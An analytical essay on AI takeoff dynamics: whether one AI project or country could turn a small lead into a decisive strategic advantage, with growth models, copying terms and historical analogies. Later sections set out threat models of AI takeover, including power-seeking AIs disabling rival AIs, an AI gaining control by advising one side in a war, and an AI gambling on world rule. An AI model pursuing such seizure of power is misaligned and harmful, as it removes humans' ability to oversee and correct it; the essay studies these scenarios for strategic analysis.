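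Hoffman suggests that projects with little hope of winning could pool their algorithms and advance faster than projects that do not join. A leader that withdrew from the market might therefore face a coalition. But if even one project believes it can take everything, the others have a reason to race against it, even those that think it is too optimistic. Secrecy makes this worse, because projects also have to worry about rivals they do not know about.

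### Fast, continuous and shared

Hanson expected the first thinking machines to be emulations of human brains. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, and Paul Christiano has become the main defender of a gradual takeoff. Christiano made his case in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated it online.

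Even in the "slow" takeoff that Christiano expects, economic growth rises from 3 percent a year to far higher rates, passing through something like 30 percent on the way. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that brings almost as much growth and military power, so the world will already be changing dramatically when superintelligence arrives.

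He supports this with an argument about money. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have justified raising half as much to train an AI that merely transforms the world, and collected enormous profits in the meantime. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. If each stage pays for itself, competitors have a reason to invest at every stage, and no project finds a huge opportunity that everyone else has missed.

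Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse technology can have a much smaller effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. On chimpanzees, Christiano replied that evolution was not trying to make them useful, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful and so should not miss such a large gain. Yudkowsky thinks the example still proves that a small change in design can bring an enormous gain, and that developers could find another such change.

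Yudkowsky also objected to the claim about mediocre self-improvement, again using the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction. Over 10,000 rounds, a reaction in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average almost vanishes, while one with an average of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. He concluded that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement.

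The two reactions diverge in the long run but look similar at first. After 100 rounds, one has shrunk by about 10 percent and the other has grown by about as much. Competitors would have nearly two years to notice which way things were going if a round of AI improvement took a week, but less than two minutes if it took a second.

So far, events better fit the order Christiano expected, with weaker AI having large effects before superintelligence. *Lossy self-improvement* describes current AI tools as abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs. But world output has not doubled in four years, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation and slow adoption would keep growth near its normal rate until very late.

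One project could get massively ahead even in a continuous takeoff, where AI develops without a sudden jump. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists such a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo. Christiano's argument supports many projects rising together only if rivals can afford to invest at each stage, which becomes harder as the stages get more expensive.

### When selling no longer pays

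Trade keeps rivals at similar levels of capability only while selling an innovation is more profitable than keeping it. Yudkowsky argues that very high returns would make keeping it more profitable, and gives the example of a discovery that its finder exploits within five seconds.

Hanson focused on how fast one AI system grew relative to the rest of the world. If every project can get high returns, they would all rise together, so a local takeoff requires one project to get returns that the others cannot.

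Hanson also distrusted the mathematics behind explosive growth. A model of two factors that speed each other up can produce growth that accelerates to infinity if it leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. Real economies contain dozens of factors that speed each other up, yet they usually grow at a steady exponential rate, with rare jumps to a faster one. For a single project to grow explosively on its own, it would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything that slows it down, and Hanson saw no series of insights in AI research that could drive such growth.

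This answer is convincing if high returns build up through steps that others can see and copy, but less so if they come from one discovery that stays hidden until its owner has used it. The economic record Hanson uses also comes entirely from periods when people did the inventing, so it may be a poor guide to an economy where AIs do.

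## When does a small lead grow, and when does it shrink?

Hanson distrusted models in which growth feeds on itself until it accelerates to infinity. The simplest of them is a single equation, and applying it to two projects at once shows what makes a lead widen. Let A be a project's capability, for example how much research its AI systems do in a day, and suppose it grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r

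The left side is the capability the project adds per year. The number k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly growth depends on current capability. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k times A^(r−1). If r is 1, this rate is k, so a project grows by the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, the percentage rises as the project becomes more capable, so growth is superexponential. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as the project becomes more capable.

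Suppose k is 0.1 a year, the leader starts at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9, and neither learns from the other. With r = 1, both grow at 10 percent a year, and the leader stays 1.11 times as capable as the follower. With r = 1/2, that ratio falls to about 1.05 after twenty years.

When r = 2, capability grows at the rate kA², so one divided by capability falls by exactly k every year. For the leader, this number starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, so after nine years it is 0.1 and the leader's capability is 10. For the follower, it starts at 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and after nine years it is 0.21, so the follower's capability is about 4.7. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's has grown from 1.11 to about 2.1. After 9.9 years the leader is at 100 and the follower at 8.3, a ratio of about 12. At ten years the leader's capability would be infinite, so the equation must stop describing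 anything real before then.

Measured in time, though, the follower never falls further behind. It takes 1.1 years to reach the leader's starting point, then follows the same path 1.1 years behind the leader, like the rival in Yudkowsky's example that stays seven days behind.

### Adding a follower that copies

Real projects learn from each other. Let L be the leader's capability and F the follower's, keep r = 2, and let the follower also gain a share d of the gap each year by copying:

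dF/dt = kF² + d(L − F)

This toy model is for illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to real projects. The number d combines all the ways a follower learns from a leader, from theft to buying access.

The ratio L/F shrinks when the follower's percentage growth is higher than the leader's. The leader grows at the rate kL. The follower grows at kF through its own research, plus d(L − F)/F through copying. The ratio therefore shrinks when

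kF + d(L − F)/F > kL

Subtracting kF from both sides leaves d(L − F)/F > k(L − F). The gap L − F is on both sides and cancels, and multiplying by F gives

d > kF

The right side is the yearly percentage by which the follower's own research raises its capability. So the leader's proportional lead shrinks only while the percentage of the gap that copying removes each year is higher than this rate.

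If the follower copies 30 percent of the gap each year, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls at first, because the copying rate is well above the 9 percent a year that the follower's own research adds. The ratio falls to about 1.04 in the seventh year. By then the follower's capability has reached 3 and its own growth rate has reached 30 percent, and after that the ratio rises again.

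| Years | Leader | Follower without copying | Ratio | Follower with copying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 1.06 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 | 68 | 1.5 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 112 | 184 | 5.4 |

Copying keeps the two projects almost level for most of the ten years. But if the rate of copying is fixed, the leader still pulls away eventually.

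The amount of copying needed to close a lead depends on the exponent r. With r = 1, any copying moves the ratio between the projects toward 1, because their own growth rates are equal. With r between 1 and 2, d needs to exceed only r − 1 times the follower's own growth rate to close a small gap. If r is 1.2, copying keeps a small gap from growing until the follower's own growth rate reaches five times d.

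### Does copying speed up too?

The toy model formalizes an argument from Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted for the sake of argument that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that leaks and successful spying would not become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because people would not have changed and would still work in companies and governments and use more or less the same internet. In the equation, this means that d stays near its present value while kF rises.

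Kokotajlo's historical cases are mixed evidence. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. Britain, as he recalled, passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled it out anyway. He thought whole economies leak much more than AI projects do. The Soviet delay is only partly evidence about secrecy, since the country had to build an industry to use what its spies had learned.

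Whether d stays fixed depends on who does the copying. Staff change employers and spies infiltrate organisations at human speed, but a follower with good AI of its own could use it to reverse-engineer the leader's products or work out a method from a published result. If d grows in proportion to the follower's capability, so that d = cF, the condition for the ratio to close becomes c > k. Both sides are now constants, so a follower that copies well enough to keep up at the start can go on keeping up. But this follower needs products or published results to work from, and a leader that stops selling and publishing removes most of them.

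Kokotajlo expected leaders to be able to afford that. He pointed out that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, and he saw no reason why faster progress would make investors 10 to 100 times less patient.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that in his earlier argument he had confused a lead in the number of ideas a project keeps to itself with a lead in time. He compared projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that enters the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top.

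Now suppose the leader makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research, which the follower can use too. The leader's lead in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks a lot. If the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower picks up 100 ideas a year, the follower is a year behind. If public research speeds up tenfold and the follower picks up 1,000 ideas a year, it is only about five weeks behind.

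Kokotajlo concluded that a project contributing a small part of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through such a takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He recommended leaving the original post out of a collection of the year's best. The correction removes his reason for expecting a lead in time to last by itself. It does not show that rivals would stay level, because a five-week lead can still be large when everything moves ten times as fast.

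"Months behind" has two meanings as well. It can mean how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that the second can be much longer, using a model with the same copying term as the toy model above. Copying slows down as the gap closes, since there is less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the second period is longer than the first by the factor

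(1 + u) log(1 + u) / u

where u is the speed of copying divided by the speed of own research at the moment the leader stops, and the logarithm is the natural one. If copying starts out four times as fast as own research, the factor is about 2.

Gan's main scenario assumes that a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Those two figures imply that the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and that copying supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. The 81 percent is not a measurement, because both assumptions are judgements that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is also sensitive to those assumptions. In the simpler steady-speed version, copying supplies 94 percent if the follower is four months behind and 58 percent if it is eight.

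Gan also proves that copying alone cannot put a follower in front. If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research at speed a, the gap settles at (v − a) divided by the share of the gap copied each month, so the follower stays behind whenever v is greater than a. The toy model has the same property, because its copying term falls to zero when the projects are level. To overtake, a follower needs an advantage of its own, such as more chips or abler researchers. Raising people's intelligence could provide one by increasing k, or help a follower copy faster by increasing d.

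### Where the exponent comes from

Everything so far depends on r, and there are several accounts of what determines it. The best known is Nick Bostrom's. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* summarise the chapter of his book in which he writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount and quality of the effort put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The equation is true by definition, and what matters is how the two quantities change. If an AI supplies all the effort in proportion to its capability and recalcitrance stays constant, then r = 1. If recalcitrance rises in step with capability, the two increases cancel and growth is only linear. For r to equal 2, recalcitrance would have to halve each time capability doubled.

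Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level, because a project could buy far more hardware and an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly read the whole internet. A commenter on the notes asked why these easy gains would still be there, when projects would already have used them to reach human level. The commenter turned out to be right. Developers trained language models on much of the internet, using huge numbers of chips, long before the models could do research.

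Bostrom's idea of the crossover matters more for locality. The crossover is the point after which a system's own actions drive most of its improvement, rather than the work of others. An ordinary company is far from this point, as Engelbart's team was. In the notes' example, Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, so making search 10 percent faster speeds up the next improvement by only 0.05 percent. If Google's products instead organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10 percent improvement in all of them might make the staff almost 10 percent more productive.

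Before the crossover, most of a project's acceleration comes from outside, like the wind behind Kokotajlo's car, and its rivals can get the same help. After the crossover, most of it comes from the project itself, and rivals get only what leaks or what the project sells. One criticism in the notes is that Bostrom never says where the crossover lies or how large a project must become to reach it. Investment in promising technologies often rises without any one project starting to produce most of its own inputs. The crossover is easier to imagine for AI that does research than for a search engine.

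Economists derive r from the study of research itself. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the steps. A standard model by the economist Charles Jones has two effects that slow discovery. Twice as many researchers working at the same time find less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work, and a number λ of at most 1 measures this. Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, which a second number, β, measures. The rate of discovery is then proportional to

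(research labour)^λ × A^(1−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But suppose that AIs do all the research and that A is their efficiency, meaning how much work they do per chip. The amount of research labour is then the number of chips times A. Substituting this into the formula gives an extra A^λ, and for a fixed number of chips the whole exponent becomes

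r = 1 + λ − β

r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and leads widen. If λ stays at 0.6 but β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and leads narrow, even though machines do all the research in both cases. Ord points out that the derivation gives a lower bound, because it describes an explosion of efficiency, not intelligence, and AIs could also use their time to make their successors smarter.

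Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether AI has crossed this same threshold, which they call by a different name. Growth accelerates by itself if a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than 1 percent. By their rough calculation, this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

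They also describe how r could be above 1 for a while and then fall. This could happen if training depends on two processes whose costs add up, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress would speed up until the improved process cost almost nothing, and then the other process would limit it. The leader's ratio over its rivals would widen during the speed-up and then stop widening. Revenue could instead strengthen the loop for whichever project earns the most, because a firm whose better AI brings in more revenue can buy more chips and train an even better AI.

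### Growth without an explosion date

In the equation with r above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation. With A log A in place of A^r, capability still grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. He suggests that if A is the number of AI researchers, log A could describe how each one's contribution rises slightly with the total because they learn from each other.

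The difference for a rival is how long it has to respond. Suppose capability grows at 0.1 × A log A a year, with the leader starting at 10 and the follower at 9. If the follower doesn't copy the leader, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1.3 after ten years, 2.2 after twenty, 8.3 after thirty and more than 300 after forty. The follower stays five and a half months behind. The gap eventually becomes enormous, but unlike in the r = 2 example, it doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

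This still treats improvement as continuous, although AIs improve in rounds. Ord shows that the generation time, the length of a round, decides whether a true blow-up is possible, with capability reaching infinity in a finite time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. For a blow-up, generation time must approach zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Rounds of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on would allow this because they never add up to more than a year, but rounds of a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit.

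Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs design the chips they will run on. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. After four years there would have been infinitely many doublings. In reality, factories take time to build. Ord estimates that one round of the improvement loop takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months for better pretraining, and seconds for redesigning the software around a fixed model. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones advance too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation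 need not shorten the next, and that checking the results may take more and more resources.

Ord thinks the most plausible course has several phases, and a rival's position would be different in each. If a rival stays six months behind without copying, and each generation doubles capability, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable as the rival when generations take a year. When they take a month, the leader is six doublings ahead, or 64 times as capable. The ratio grows during this superexponential phase because generations are getting shorter.

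Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. When the rival reaches the same minimum, the ratio stays constant from then on. If the rival has fewer chips and cannot make its generations as short, the ratio keeps growing. With generations of four weeks for the leader and five for the rival, it increases about sixfold every year. In the last phase, the leader approaches a ceiling, set for example by the physical limits of computing or by a lack of training data. A rival with the same ceiling can then nearly catch up, so even a huge ratio is temporary unless the leader has used it to gain a lasting advantage.

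These ratios also depend on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system, but Elo is the logarithm of another measure, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. A project could be far ahead on one scale and barely ahead on the other. A lead measured in months is the same on both, because they rank the systems in the same order.

Ord warns that measurements taken over a limited period can't show whether an intelligence explosion will continue, because that depends on returns nobody has reached yet. An estimate like the one by Cunningham and colleagues is therefore useful evidence about leads now, but much weaker evidence about leads in three years. Ord told Rob Wiblin (2026) in a July interview that he thinks AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he stresses that a constant tenfold speedup, with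 no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

The same arithmetic applies to whole economies, where the trade that Hanson emphasised is easier to include. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that when countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed, so the American economy would remain about eight times the size of the British one. AI that can do both mental and physical work could change this, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers. More workers would produce more output, and growth would become superexponential. Forethought models this with the r = 2 equation, using output in place of capability. In the model, without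 trade or copying, the largest economy grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99 percent of the world's output. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Trade can keep a leading country from extending its lead, because countries that trade extensively grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if all other countries formed a bloc, it would have 75 percent and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than 50 percent of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else.

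Forethought thinks this is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States' share to about 70 percent. (This is roughly the result if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's goes from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

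The 50 percent threshold has a counterpart among AI projects. In the r = 2 example without copying, two followers at 0.9 that pooled everything would count as 1.8 and pull far ahead of the leader at 1.0. Adding their capabilities makes sense if capability means an amount of research labour, but not if the leader is ahead because its AI has ideas that no number of weaker AIs would have, or if the two followers mostly duplicate each other's work.

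Another problem is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build its own. Forethought thinks a country might accept the losses from a break in trade. If the break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The loss would not last long if economies were doubling every year or faster, and just threatening a break might be enough to win better terms of trade.

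The strongest objection, according to Forethought's analysis, is the diffusion of technology, which helped Japan and China to catch up in the twentieth century. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing, had already made it much easier to build similar systems. Foreign buyers can also take apart a chip or a robot to see how it works.

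Trade would make copying even harder to prevent. AI supplies mental work, and most of the factories and workers it would direct are outside the United States. An American AI company would therefore earn a lot from work such as telling workers in a German factory how to build robots. Those robots, and the next generation of robots they build, would be in Germany. A government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

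Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending its export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also make the effort. This agrees with the toy model, in which a leader can widen the ratio by raising its own growth rate or lowering d. Forethought adds that lowering d costs money and requires many companies to act against their own interests.

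Forethought is less worried about precedent. The concern is that if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this might refuse to join the first split. But a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop part of the country from breaking away.

Besides growth, a country that was temporarily far ahead could gain a lasting advantage by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the country could claim most of the rest. Even if it got only a share in proportion to its economy, it would keep that share after other countries had caught up in technology.

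A single company could coordinate more easily than a country and could more easily refuse trades that help its rivals, but it would still need factories and machines. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To exceed that in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. The author at first thought this unlikely, estimating a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI arrives, but later judged it more plausible for the far more capable AI that would follow an explosion in software.

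## When would a lead turn into control?

A company that owned more than half of the world's capital could probably get its way through the size of its holdings alone. But a project might gain control much earlier, by disabling its rivals while they were still larger. It might also outgrow them all and still not have control, because they could do it too much damage.

A project with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the world completely, but Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

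A newer definition also requires the advantage to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how foreign governments might see an American lead in AI, defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. The United States had a huge advantage as the only country with atomic bombs, but it lasted only from 1945 to 1949. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a leader in AI that passes a certain point can instead keep its lead indefinitely or even extend it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that AI methods spread through too many channels for a temporary advantage in speed to become permanent.

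Nuclear weapons are the main reason military superiority may fall short of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would have complete domination only with a "strategic monopoly", which would let it prevent nuclear retaliation too.

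Even in hindsight it can be hard to tell whether a country had a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarised Bostrom's chapter on the subject for an online reading group, whose members argued about the American atomic monopoly. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking the Soviet Union at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have taken over the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard to do.

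### The gap and the speed

Bostrom compares the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff lasts a week, a project three months ahead finishes before its rival begins. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the two projects go through almost all of it at the same time.

Takeoffs of about a year are harder to judge. In Bostrom's example, the leader starts six months before its rival. It needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, after which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. By then, the rival is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

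This assumes that the rival learns nothing useful from the leader in the meantime. Bostrom says the spread of ideas could narrow the gap, as could regulation or governments seizing the winnings. He also expects governments to monitor the leading projects or take them over if they see an intelligence explosion coming, so the people who build the AI may not end up controlling it.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton. A member of the reading group attributed this to different attitudes to risk. A government would probably not gamble on an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that cared only about the expected result might.

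The AI would also have to act as one party. KatjaGrace points out that copies of a single program could together be far more productive than all of humanity without giving anyone control, because different owners would use them for different purposes.

### How much of the world does control require?

Paul Christiano replied to Bostrom, in a guest contribution to the same notes, that new technologies usually spread. He added that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes up for the group's small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

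A 10,000-fold gain would turn $1 billion into $10 trillion, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2014. Christiano called this only a modest fraction, and said that a team with a 1,000-fold gain would still be smaller than the world's militaries. The gain needed depends heavily on the starting budget, and a project that already had $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach $10 trillion.

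The commenter diegocaleiro objected that a project does not need to outproduce the world. Controlling a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project could also take wealth that others had created.

Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which takes large investments in personnel and equipment. He thought others were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs without serious consequences. An AI might do reasonably well against a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

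He gave more weight to the possibility that the value of resources could change abruptly. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if the ability to do AI research suddenly became worth more than everything else. The change would have to surprise other investors, who would otherwise have bought in beforehand.

The group's favourite example of a small force gaining control was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. Cortés and Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men. Other members objected that European diseases had contributed greatly to the Spanish victories and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too. For example, it might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge afterwards. In his *Review*, he also imagines a corporation gaining control of the American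 government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it.

The conquests show that comparing total resources can be badly misleading. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the Aztecs and Incas had no warning and had never seen such an opponent, while governments have been reading about AI takeovers for years. Christiano's estimate works better as an upper limit on the share of world output a project would need. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review* suggested that a project with more than half of world output could probably win by direct force, and that any subtler route would require less. How much less is unknown, because there is no precedent for taking over the world by persuasion.

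### Lag, attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave resources aside and count only time. They imagine two AIs that both seek power and can plan strategically. The first wants to disable the second before it becomes a threat, and the second wants to protect itself. An attack, in their sense, is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four quantities:

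- The lag is how long after the first AI the second one begins its takeoff.
- Takeoff time is how long an AI needs before it can act freely and plan an attack or a defence.
- Attack time is how long it then needs to prepare and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it then needs to prepare and complete a defence.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI's defence is ready after the lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the first AI prevails when

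attack time < lag + defence time

The second AI loses if it lags by even an hour when attack and defence take equally long, and it loses even with no lag when defence takes longer.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one an average and a spread (the standard deviation) and calculate the chance that the first AI prevails. Their two cases, taking the unit as days, are:

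| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (spread 3) | 6 (spread 1) | 3 (spread 1) | almost 1 |
| 15 (spread 3) | 30 (spread 3) | 3 (spread 1) | about 0.003 |

When the lag is 60 days, the first AI is ready before the defence by an average margin of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of this margin is the square root of 3² + 1² + 1², or 3.3 days. The average is therefore about 17 standard deviations above zero, so a negative margin is practically impossible. When the lag is 15 days, the average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of 4.4 days. The first AI prevails only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens about three times in a thousand.

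Both answers look so certain partly because the spreads are small. If the 30-day attack time had a spread of 15 days, which is still optimistic for something nobody has observed, the chance would rise from 0.3 percent to about 22 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attack may well be quicker than defence, at least at first, based on evidence from computer security. If attacker and defender each find one weakness among many, they have probably found different ones, and the attack succeeds. But a defender that has the resources to find and fix nearly all the weaknesses has the advantage, so heavy investment in defence before any takeoff could favour the defender.

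### What the model leaves out

Takeoff time cancels out only because of the model's assumptions. In the model, an attack succeeds whenever the defence is unfinished, however capable the attacker is. Speeding up towards the end of the takeoff therefore makes no difference, although Bostrom thought it would help the leader by making it far more capable than its rival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the course of the takeoff would matter if success depended on relative capability. The length of the takeoff would also matter if anyone could intervene while it was happening, since a longer takeoff would give them more time.

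The simplest version also has the first AI attack automatically. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let it weigh the possible outcomes, it still usually attacks, unless failure would leave it much worse off, which could happen through nuclear retaliation or the loss of valuable trade.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival might disable it while it was preparing to attack. Having many rivals also makes a lead less likely to turn into control, since the leader must beat all of them. If it had a 90 percent chance against each of five rivals, and the contests were independent, it would have a 59 percent chance of beating them all.

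Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the AIs do not bargain. They cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may fight when they have reasons to bluff about their strength or cannot trust each other's promises. They think both conditions would hold here, because the leading AI could accept concessions and still gain by attacking. Their assumption is plausible for two AIs that can't inspect each other, but less so if they can verify each other's code or if a third party can enforce agreements.

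The model's largest omission is people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that it doesn't suit a conflict between AI and humanity, which would be more like a conventional war, and that lag and takeoff time have no natural meaning for humans. An AI that had disabled its only AI rival would still face human armies and governments. So the model describes how one AI could prevail over other AIs, which is only part of a decisive strategic advantage.

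### Can a slow takeoff be enough?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could gain control without a sudden takeoff. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution but ran 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo first considered what a thirty-year lead had meant in the past. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed there was about a 90 percent chance that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of about 1910. He thought several countries in the last 300 years could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier, and that only other powers at about the same level stopped them. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and a company might plausibly be that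 far ahead.

In his scenario the leading companies keep their discoveries to themselves, but leaks and sales still reduce the leader's advantage from a year to six months. He thought six months could be enough for control. But he overestimated the lead by equating it with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, when a speedup of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for six months to equal thirty years.

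A more serious flaw, which he found later, was that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead that a project needs falls from thirty years to three. But if the project's existing three-year lead rests on a fixed stock of private ideas, that lead also shrinks tenfold, to about four months. The project still has only a tenth of the lead it needs, so the speedup has not helped it.

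Kokotajlo still held that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of a few months to three years are common. He also thought a corporation would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A project that does so much of the research itself depends less on discoveries its rivals can also use. The 30 percent is a guess, with no calculation given. By then Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he still doubted that a company could.

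Winning a war may take less than a thirty-year lead. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a lead of one to three years could be decisive with superintelligence. The American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers. Aschenbrenner stresses that the coalition's technology was better but not unfathomably so. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also left Iraq's government in power, so the war is evidence about winning battles but not about ruling afterwards.

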